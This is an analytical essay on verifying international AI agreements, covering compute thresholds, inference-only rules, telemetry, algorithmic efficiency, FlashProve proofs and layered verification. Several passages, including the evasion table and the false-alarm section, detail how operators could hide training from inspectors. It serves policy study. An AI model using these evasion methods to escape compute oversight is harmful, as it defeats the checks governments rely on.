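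New knowledge has to come from new data. Lu distinguishes mid-training, which gives a model knowledge of a field such as medicine or a company's documents, from post-training, which draws out behavior such as following instructions. Adding knowledge generally takes more tokens and so a larger training run. But the 100 million tokens in the worked example could contain a good part of a specialist literature, and Lu notes that small models with strong training often beat larger general ones in their field.

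Whether training teaches new skills or brings out existing ones matters to an agreement, because a ban on training cannot remove a skill that is already in the weights. A user who can check a model's answers may be able to bring out such a skill by sampling more of them. Bringing out existing skills may also be dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to cap how well pretrained models may predict text. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, although they are unsure how far post-training can go without better pretraining. If they are right, the most consequential training of the next few years could be post-training, the kind that most resembles inference.

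### Allowing only inference from approved models

One response is to forbid training rather than measure it. States would agree on a list of approved models, and monitored chips could run only those models. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, lists "only being used for inference and not training" among the claims that operators should be able to prove.

A rule that monitored chips may run only approved, frozen models is easy to check. The same weights, code and input should produce the same output, so an inspector can recompute a few randomly chosen answers and compare them. New weights would fail this check even if producing them took very little computing. The rule also blocks the usual form of reinforcement learning on those chips, because each round needs an updated model that nobody has approved.

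Such checks would make a pause on training less costly. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), the tools are not ready, and a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the data centers could run again and serve customers.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that fairly simple measures could be enough to slow training. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase new weights before the operator had finished uploading them. Another is to recompute enough of the output to leave less than 0.01 percent of it for hidden messages, so that a developer could not smuggle out the attempts needed for reinforcement learning. According to the article, any one of its measures would probably make training infeasible with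 current methods. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them, unless AI sped up the research.

Adapters weaken the case for memory wipes because they transfer quickly. Over a 1 gigabit per second connection, 140 GB of new weights take 19 minutes to arrive, but a 0.4 GB adapter takes about three seconds. Wiping is also slow at present. In an early engineering test, wiping one rack in a way that an outsider could verify took about a day.

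Cryptography offers an alternative to recomputation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to a particular model and then prove that a given response came from it, without showing the inspector the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. That is too much to prove every answer, but if the inspector demanded proof for one answer in 10,000, chosen at random afterwards, the proofs would add less than 1 percent to the operator's computing. An operator who had faked 30,000 answers would have a 5 percent chance of escaping detection. But the proofs cover only the answers that the operator declares, so the inspector would still have to find out what the chips did the rest of the time.

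Researchers are increasingly interested in inference-only verification, and *AI 2040* recommends starting with it and adding verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on this approach, though Lui does not consider it useless. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui thinks this is arguably harder to build, but it would let some training continue.

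Lui has good reason to be cautious. Distillation and data generation can pass every check under an inference-only rule, because an approved model did write the text. The violation happens later, when a student model is trained on that text using unmonitored chips, and a small student needs only a handful of them. Capability can also grow while the weights stay fixed. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models keep improving when they get more compute for a task than they ever had in training, and expects developers to get better at exploiting this. If states later wanted to permit some training, perhaps to repair a dangerous flaw in an approved model, they would need verification methods that nobody had developed.

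### Limiting training by amount

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, requires no approval or monitoring for training below 10²² FLOP, so a fine-tuning run under that threshold would be legal and inspectors would have no reason to look for it. The same run would violate a rule that allows only inference, so inspectors enforcing that rule would have to be able to detect it.

A limit on the amount of post-training again requires the inspector to measure totals. An operator could improve one model through hundreds of fine-tuning runs, each below the threshold, so the inspector has to add up every run in the model's history, but telemetry does not show which runs belong together. Reinforcement learning also makes the total uncertain, because it depends on utilization. At 40 percent utilization, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours come to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over MIRI's limit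 for post-training. With the slower generation assumed earlier, average utilization is about 15 percent and the total is 5 × 10²², half the limit. Chip-hours alone therefore do not establish whether the run was legal, and the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used do not measure utilization in this sense.

Inspectors inside the company could settle many of these questions. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors physical access to the leading developers, along with read-only access to their code, work logs and internal messages. An inspector who can read the code that starts a job can see whether the job's outputs go to customers or into a training set. This access would reveal far more than power or network data, including research that the developer may guard as closely as the weights.

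If the readings are genuine and cover every chip, telemetry alone can support a limit on large training runs, because their weight updates are hard to disguise across hundreds of chips. If the limit also counts the attempts generated for reinforcement learning, the inspector has to treat all unexplained inference as possible training, which gives a safe but very loose upper bound on training. Telemetry can't confirm compliance with a ban on all training as long as light fine-tuning can go undetected. It also can't confirm that a chip is running an approved model, because a fine-tuned copy has the same number of weights as the original and does the same calculations for each token, so it draws the same power and fills the same memory.

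## When the same compute buys more capability

Even if inspectors could measure every training run exactly, a limit on compute might fail because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each FLOP. The argument has four steps:

1. Agreements set their limits in FLOP.
2. Their purpose is to keep developers from reaching dangerous capabilities.
3. The FLOP needed to reach any given capability falls each year.
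4. A fixed limit therefore prevents less each year, even if everyone obeys it and inspectors can prove it.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The third is a question of measurement, and the conclusion also requires that better methods work for developers who stay below the limit.

Researchers describe these gains with the idea of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years

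effective compute = physical compute × gᵗ

Take a capability that first requires 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the factor after five years is 3⁵, or 243, and the same capability requires

3 × 10²⁷ ÷ 243 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, the original run would occupy about 240,000 H100s for a year. Five years later, 1,000 H100s would be enough to reach the same capability in a year, and satellites could not reliably find a site that small. If 1 percent of the 2025 chip stock is outside large sites, those chips could not have completed the original run in a year even if someone had connected them all. Five years later, the same chips could complete 200 runs of equal capability at once.

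### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. The study covered only pretraining, so it left out gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training. It also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, one of its researchers, now calls that assumption clearly false and accepts that it could have made the estimate too high or too low.

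Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single capability scale, then compares their training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average.

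The lines are often based on only a few models, and their slopes range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that this spread made the method unreliable and that newer models were more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind. But the critic also predicted that the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, so the two sides disagreed more about the method than about the likely pace.

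In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training. At the other extreme, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) adds up the gains from specific inventions and gets about 2.1-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, from the same group, isolates the gains from algorithms by holding data and model size fixed.

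| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers | Time for a tenfold fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 4.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Known inventions, 2012–2023 | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× (1.5–64×) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (2–50×) | Mostly pretraining | 1.3 years |
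| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× (2–50×) | All training | 1 year |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 7–10 months |

The choice of estimate matters a great deal for verification, because a site with 240,000 H100s is easy to find but one with fewer than about 10,000 may not be. The run in the example would shrink to 10,000 H100s in 6.8 years at 1.6-fold a year, 2.9 years at threefold, and 1.4 years at tenfold.

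Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. A developer trying to match an existing model knows it can be done, and can often learn from published methods or train on the stronger model's outputs. A developer trying to surpass every existing model has none of this help. The highest rates in the table therefore apply to capabilities that someone has already reached. If an agreement stopped the frontier from advancing, a small project that caught up would have no stronger model to copy, so the rate of catching up would probably be little help in predicting how soon it could surpass the frontier.

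### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether a better method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. They trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, replacing modern components with older ones and measuring how much more compute the models then needed.

Most of the tested changes made little difference, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design called the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. The switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, stood out because its benefit grew with scale. It reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

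The researchers then extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the Transformer and another 3.7-fold gain from dividing the compute better between model size and data. Smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold, but the first two account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. In small training runs, all known improvements together give less than a 100-fold gain.

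If this is right, a cap on compute also slows the growth in efficiency, because developers can't benefit from methods that help only above the cap. Past rates of efficiency growth may also overstate the rate under an agreement. The compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year in the period studied, so some of the apparent progress came from using the same few inventions at larger scales, and that part would stop if budgets stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a researcher could easily mistake this effect for a steady stream of new discoveries.

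This gives limited protection, however, because the 3,360-fold gain is at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 77 times below the prohibition threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Developers who obeyed the treaty could therefore use the full gain. The cap would hold back only inventions whose benefits appear at still larger scales. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger.

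Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain that. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares model designs and training data from 2019 to 2025. According to the paper, a large part of the improvement came from better extraction and filtering of text, but this doesn't mean that work on model design was unimportant.

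Gains from better data are the hardest for an inspector to notice. A change in a model's design might alter its memory use or network traffic, but with a better-filtered dataset the chips still do the same calculations on the same number of tokens. Anyone can also carry the dataset out of the building on a drive.

### More computation at inference

More efficient training is one reason a training threshold may fail to limit capability. Another is that developers can use more computation on each question without changing the model's weights. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the first of these models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as a tenfold increase in training compute would have given, but with much more computation per answer.

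A model with 70 billion weights needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write a 30,000-token answer. At 5 percent utilization, one H100 would take 85 seconds. A thousand such answers would take about 24 chip-hours, too little to show up in any data center's records. Producing a million an hour would take about 24,000 H100s, enough for satellites to find. Chip accounting can therefore limit how widely people use a capability, but it can't stop someone who needs only a few very good answers.

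Regulators could try to count inference toward the legal limit, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that how much inference equals a given amount of training can vary by task, so no single conversion rate would suit every use of a model. MIRI's draft does not count inference toward its limit. Scher and colleagues focus on preventing dangerous models from being trained, and say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

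Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given test score and estimates that better algorithms cut it by a factor of about three each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. This is close to Epoch AI's 2024 figure for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the similarity is a coincidence and attributes most of the fall in inference costs to distillation. More efficient training weakens a cap on training runs, while more efficient inference weakens a cap on the total number of chips, because the same chips can do more useful work each year.

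### Capabilities that never needed much compute

Some dangerous capabilities may come from small, specialized models, which the compute threshold would miss even if it did not erode over time.

Biology is the usual example. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, an American think tank, cites research in which AI models designed working viral genomes. By the 6ND rule, a model with 7 billion weights trained on 300 billion letters of genetic sequence would take

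6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do this in 23 days. This model's size is only illustrative, but it is far below every prohibition threshold proposed so far. The same 16 chips would take six months to reach even the lower reporting threshold that the rescinded American order set for biological models.

A threshold low enough to cover such models would also cover much ordinary science. MIRI's draft explicitly permits and encourages specialized research in fields such as drug discovery, because its purpose is to prevent superintelligence. It also lets the treaty's technical body exempt medical technology from the training limits. An agreement that followed the draft could therefore prevent superintelligence and still do little about engineered viruses.

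It is uncertain how much AI adds to this danger. IFP reports that, as of mid-2025, researchers had not measured a significant benefit from AI to novices trying to create biological weapons, although models have kept improving on biology tests since. It recommends protections that do not depend on compute, such as requiring DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders, and restricting access to the small part of pathogen data that is easiest to misuse.

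### Lowering the threshold

The obvious response to rising efficiency is to lower the compute threshold. European law lets the Commission amend its threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need approval from an executive council on which the United States and China would each hold a veto.

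The drafters can also leave a margin at the start. If a dangerous capability requires m times as much compute as the limit allows, the margin lasts

T = ln(m) ÷ ln(g) years

A thousandfold margin lasts 14.7 years if efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, 6.3 years if it improves threefold, and three years if it improves tenfold. But nobody knows the rate of improvement in advance.

Lowering the limit solves the legal problem but makes verification harder. To offset a threefold yearly efficiency gain, MIRI's prohibition would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years. A single H100 could do that much training in four months. The cap on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink from 16 H100s to a fifteenth of one. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to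 try.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, consider effective compute a highly promising measure for regulators. A threshold based on it would adjust automatically as algorithms improve. But an inspector without access to the model can measure only physical compute. The efficiency factor depends on the code and training data, which operators may guard as closely as the weights. A regulator could instead estimate effective compute from a model's performance, but that requires running the model. Heim and Koessler treat compute thresholds as a way to decide which models deserve closer examination, and a somewhat outdated threshold can still serve that purpose. It is a bigger problem when the agreement has no other way to find a dangerous model.

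### Whether large developers stay ahead

Another reply is that efficiency helps everyone. If a small project can do three times as much with its chips, so can a company with a hundred times as many. Gundlach and colleagues strengthen this reply by arguing that the largest developers gain the most from new methods.

This is a good reason to doubt that a small secret project would overtake the public ones, the danger that most concerns the AI Futures Project. It is less reassuring if the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from having a particular capability. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if another company has a better one. The large developers could use their lead to prepare defenses, but they may not have long. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly released models trail the frontier by about eight months, and it expects attacks to benefit more than defenses in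 biology, where countermeasures take time to manufacture.

The reply also depends on the large developers being free to keep advancing. Under a treaty that caps everyone's training runs, honest developers would stay below the cap, while one that cheated could exceed it. The honest developers could still improve their methods, but only to the extent that the treaty allowed research.

### The compute that research itself needs

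Researchers need chips to test new methods, so an agreement that limits compute might also slow the efficiency gains that undermine it. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate of this effect on the surge in capabilities when AI systems do the research. With a tenth of the compute for research and development, the surge would be about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The estimate comes from a model, and most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency is improving now.

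The size of the experiments matters as well as their number. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher's remark that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that the best methods may look unimpressive until someone tries them in a large run. In both cases, developers confined to small experiments would make more mistakes about what works.

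A cap on individual training runs is a poor way to limit research, though. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can do 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for about 340 experiments a day at 10²² FLOP each, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no approval. Useful experiments can be far smaller. The largest runs in the study by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which takes one H100 around 40 minutes. An agreement meant to slow research by limiting compute would have to cap the total number of chips available for research.

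Such a cap works only if it applies to everyone who might share the results. A defender of the AI Futures Project's plan notes in a reply in *Additional research for Plan A* that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects. A state with a small hidden cluster could read about the results or steal them instead of running the experiments itself.

### AI systems that do the research

Most estimates of research speed come from a time when people chose the experiments, but AI systems now do a growing share of this work. IFP reports that in a long-running experiment, Anthropic's models now do much better than humans at speeding up the training of an AI model within a fixed time. In a separate project on an open problem in AI safety, the models proposed and tested hypotheses and achieved a 97 percent improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar amount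 of time.

IFP compares the two sides by time, not by compute used, so these results do not show whether AI systems could make up for a cap on chips by choosing better experiments. The AI systems also need chips to run, which leaves fewer for experiments under a fixed cap.

IFP finds the evidence weaker for research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying, than for software engineering. It cites eight months of results from Anthropic, which suggest that the company's models have quickly improved at open-ended technical tasks that require choosing among several approaches. It also cites a simple forecast by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

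It is less clear that automation has sped up AI progress as a whole. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests show its recent Mythos models on a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* examines two bottlenecks that could limit such a speedup. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. The paper concludes that AI systems could plausibly work around both, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, adds that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results.

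Past rates of efficiency gain are a weak guide to how long an agreement's compute threshold will last. A threshold set to allow for a threefold yearly gain could be outdated within months if automated research raised the rate.

### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on compute are not enough and states must also restrict research. Their draft treaty covers work on methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the compute it needs, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which of this work states must monitor and which they must ban. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code to check.

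The draft relies mainly on monitoring people to verify the ban on research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of the field. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could escape detection.

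Data from chips, power meters and logs could provide some supporting evidence of research on algorithms. Operators of a data center that only serves customers have no reason to start and stop hundreds of short training runs. If genuine telemetry showed that pattern, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the runs were for. A new model design might also set off a monitor like Kimpson's, which flags work that differs from a reference recording. Inspectors could not tell from these measurements whether an experiment was testing a forbidden training method or a better way to recognize tumors. They would also miss ideas that researchers worked out on paper, and improvements to training data.

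Models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP might be more revealing. MIRI's draft provides for testing them, and a model that performed much better than expected for its training compute could be a sign of forbidden research. But testing a model requires running it, so a state that refused all access to its weights would also have to refuse these tests.

### Pacing automated research

IFP considers a less restrictive approach. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP proposes to define pacing as a conditional rule. Governments and companies would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that research to customer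 services or safety work. IFP does not recommend doing this yet but wants the government to prepare.

An inspector checking such a rule from outside would have to distinguish chips that serve customers from chips that do research. Telemetry is badly suited to this because an AI agent that designs experiments is running inference, just like an agent that writes software for a customer. The experiments may show up as training, but the agents' work would not.

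An inspector could set an upper limit on the compute used for research by subtracting the work shown to have gone to customers. If the chips were fully busy and network taps at the edge of the building recorded a tenth of the tokens the chips could serve at full capacity, up to 90 percent of the compute might be internal. The true share could be much lower, since reasoning models produce many tokens that users never receive. Company records could narrow the estimate, and IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, including how much goes to experiments that AI systems designed.

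IFP judges that none of the technology for verifying such claims is mature and says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on it. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to build test clusters, run prize competitions and eventually build a fully verifiable data center. In one competition, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips and could win prizes for breaking those agreements undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

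A cap on the total number of chips would be easier to verify than a ban on ideas or a rule about how companies divide their compute. Larsen acknowledges that the AI Futures Project's plan would be more enforceable if it were built around limiting compute. The published version lets the chip stock grow while restricting algorithms. A cap would also address Tom Davidson's objection that, if the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly turn all the idle or restricted chips to AI research.

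## How the evidence combines, and how much certainty is enough

An operator that lies about its chips has to keep the lie consistent with its power use, network traffic and logs. Suppose a site declares 60,000 H100s but has 100,000. The declared servers' logs show a total draw of 45 MW, but the building's meter shows 70 MW after cooling is subtracted. The unexplained 25 MW is enough to run about 24,000 more H100s at full load. Neither figure would look suspicious alone, because 60,000 H100s can draw up to 63 MW and variation in cooling could account for the other 7 MW.

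Instrument error limits the precision of the comparison. A 2 percent error in measuring a 63 MW load is about 1.3 MW, enough to power 1,200 H100s. In 90 days those chips could do 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times MIRI's prohibition threshold.

| False declaration | Evidence that could contradict it | How an operator might avoid the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The building has fewer chips than it really does | Building power compared with the logs, sales records | Separate power supply for the hidden chips |
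| Busy chips are idle | Power, heat | Tampering with the meter |
| Training is inference | Supply current, bursts of traffic between chips | Light fine-tuning, or generating data to train on elsewhere |
| Forged logs are genuine | Power meters, network taps | Forging only readings that no outside instrument measures |
| A whole site does not exist | Chip register, satellite images, informants | Many small sites with unregistered chips |

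The last row is different from the others. Inside a declared building, an inspector can compare several instruments, but an undeclared building has none.

### Four tasks and six layers

Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose a scheme for combining evidence. They split the work of checking accuracy and completeness into four tasks, which they call subgoals:

1. Confirm that the chips really did the declared work.
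2. Confirm that this work obeyed the rules, for instance that a model passed a required safety test.
3. Rule out other large-scale work on declared clusters.
4. Rule out large undeclared clusters.

A well-informed cheater will cheat in the way inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have four tasks, with detection chances of 95, 95, 90 and 30 percent, the overall chance is 30 percent, and better instruments in declared buildings will not raise it. A cheater could also combine smaller violations, such as some hidden time on declared chips and a small secret cluster. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the size threshold for each task at, for example, half the overall threshold.

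They then describe six layers of verification, each of which would cover all four tasks.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Signed records of what each chip ran | Chips may be insecure and hard to replace |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar measurements, plus recomputation | Large margins of error |
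| Whistleblower programs | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal violations unintentionally | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages, hacking | Hard for other countries to check |

The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues also treat much of the evidence available without the weights as supplementary. Their 15 supplementary methods, which include satellite images and workload classification, are too limited or too easy to evade to complete any of the four tasks alone. Their three technical layers assume that the operator's declaration includes its weights, which secured computers then analyze. If a state refused to allow this, taps and sensors could still help to rule out undeclared work, but they could not show that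 a model had passed a safety test.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with substantial redundancy. They expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research advances considerably, while whistleblower programs could start with little preparation.

### What could defeat several layers at once

Six layers are much better than one only if they fail separately. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation. If the layers are independent, the chance that all six miss it is

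0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 percent

If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that rely on people, the chance that all six fail is 0.5², or 25 percent. Several problems would affect more than one layer, although Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent".

The most serious weakness is an incomplete chip count. Signed records, taps and sensors cover only the chips inspectors know about. To deal with hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues propose tracking each chip from the factory to its destruction, or building chips and servers that block forbidden work. Neither method automatically covers chips sold before the agreement. Someone has to find those chips first, and the records, taps and sensors will miss any that the search misses.

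Another shared weakness is that the operator controls the building. Taps, sensors and secured computers all depend on seals, cameras and tamper-resistant boxes, so a state that learned to open one kind of seal unnoticed might defeat several instruments. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technical methods share security problems. Secure hardware also has a poor record. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data on a chip.

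Extra instruments also don't help when a monitored model generates training data for a model elsewhere, because power, traffic and logs all correctly indicate inference.

The layers that rely on people all weaken as secret projects get smaller. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each person who knows of a violation has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one will is 94 percent for 287 people but only 18 percent for 20. The 1 percent figure is invented for illustration, but exposure does become less likely when fewer people know. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of staff that developers need.

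Evidence from people and evidence from instruments can also make up for each other's weaknesses. To plant a weakness in a chip design, a state would need the help of engineers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues interviewed a manufacturing specialist who said that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing design. Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's permission, so they could keep gathering evidence if that state expelled the inspectors.

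Because of these overlaps, the scheme has closer to three independent sources than six: instruments at declared sites, insiders willing or likely to talk, and foreign intelligence. If each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, all three would miss it 12.5 percent of the time.

### False alarms across a whole fleet

The instruments also have to avoid accusing honest operators. Kimpson's monitor on the supply current of a single chip raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips raised false alarms at that rate, independently of one another, the inspector would receive

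100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour

or about 273,000 a day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would be worse, with 8.8 million false flags a day from the same fleet.

Kimpson's alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, which occurred while the chip was idle. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fleet runs from about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour. Even this range may not hold for busy chips, because the test hardly covered them.

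The inspector does not have to investigate every alarm. At the measured rate, a chip doing only permitted work would raise an average of 2.7 alarms a day. If the alarms are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 13 or more in a day is about six in a million. Among 100,000 such chips, fewer than one a day, on average, would raise that many. A chip that trained for a few minutes every half hour would raise around 48 a day. The inspector should also record how long each alarm lasts, because a chip that trains all day might raise only one.

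An operator could try to stay below the threshold by training on all 100,000 chips for just four minutes a day. H100s running at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization would do 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days on this schedule, close to MIRI's prohibition threshold. Few chips would look suspicious on their own. But if each chip raised one extra alarm a day, the fleet's daily total of alarms would rise from 273,000 to 373,000. The inspector would easily notice this increase, because random variation would normally change the total by only about 500, the square root of 273,000.

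The timing of alarms also helps distinguish a real run from false alarms. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP that occupied 325 H100s for 90 days would set off alarms on most of the chips within seconds of each other. False alarms on the same chips would arrive about a minute and a half apart on average, and ten within ten seconds would practically never happen by chance. To use this, the inspector has to know which chips are connected, which they could learn from an inventory of the site's cables.

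All these calculations assume that the errors are independent and that the inspector knows the normal rate. Pooling does not remove errors that many chips share. A software update or a new kind of customer request could set off thousands of alarms at once, and an operator could schedule forbidden training for the same day to hide it. Before relying on fleet totals, inspectors would need months of recordings from real data centers that include normal changes in software and workload.

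### Alarms that outside evidence cannot settle

Suppose 400 connected chips set off an alarm that lasts three days, and the operator says it was testing a new image generator. The inspector can check this explanation against the site's power use and network traffic, then watch the operator run the image generator again. If the new recording matches the old one, the inspector may be satisfied without seeing the weights, but would still have to make sure the operator did not run forbidden training both times.

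If the recordings differ, or the operator refuses, someone has to decide how far to go. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe steps:

1. Ask for an explanation.
2. Carry out a focused investigation.
3. Demand more intrusive checks, limited to the work in question.
4. Demand a temporary pause of the cluster.
5. Impose partial penalties.

The later steps are expensive if the alarm is false. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 H100s for a week costs about $34 million. A rival state could also use a doubtful alarm as an excuse to demand secrets. An agreement therefore needs to limit in advance what inspectors may see after each kind of alarm.

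A more intrusive check could take place inside a sealed group of computers that releases little information, ideally just a yes or no. Fixed software could do the examination, but its designers would have to anticipate every case. Human auditors are more flexible but remember what they see. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI agents might eventually do the examination, since they could investigate unexpected cases and then have their memory wiped. Baker and colleagues considered it unclear when such agents would be capable and reliable enough.

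An operator could refuse the sealed examination too. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as presumed evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, an operator with something to hide would do better to refuse every time.

### What recomputation and cryptographic proofs add

Unlike power and telemetry data, recomputation can show which model ran and whether the declaration matches the work the chips did. In the design by Baker and colleagues, the inspector supplies and runs the secured computers that hold the operator's weights, while the operator supervises their use and controls what information leaves. The operator has to accept some risk that the inspector will smuggle secrets out. The inspector risks accepting false training records constructed to pass a partial check, so further tests would have to look for them.

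A successful check of declared work does not rule out a second, undeclared job. Baker and colleagues therefore combine recomputation with power measurements, which should show whether the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham found with an A100 that an energy total can leave a lot of room for hidden work, even when the inspector reruns the declared job.

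Cryptographic proofs let the operator keep its weights private. Anthropic suggests they could help check compliance with requirements to pace AI development.

Anthropic's FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, so proving every answer from 10,000 busy H100s would take another 700,000 to 950,000 H100s. Checking a proof takes little computing. According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic tested FlashProve on a Meta model with 400 billion weights. The proof for one request was about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds.

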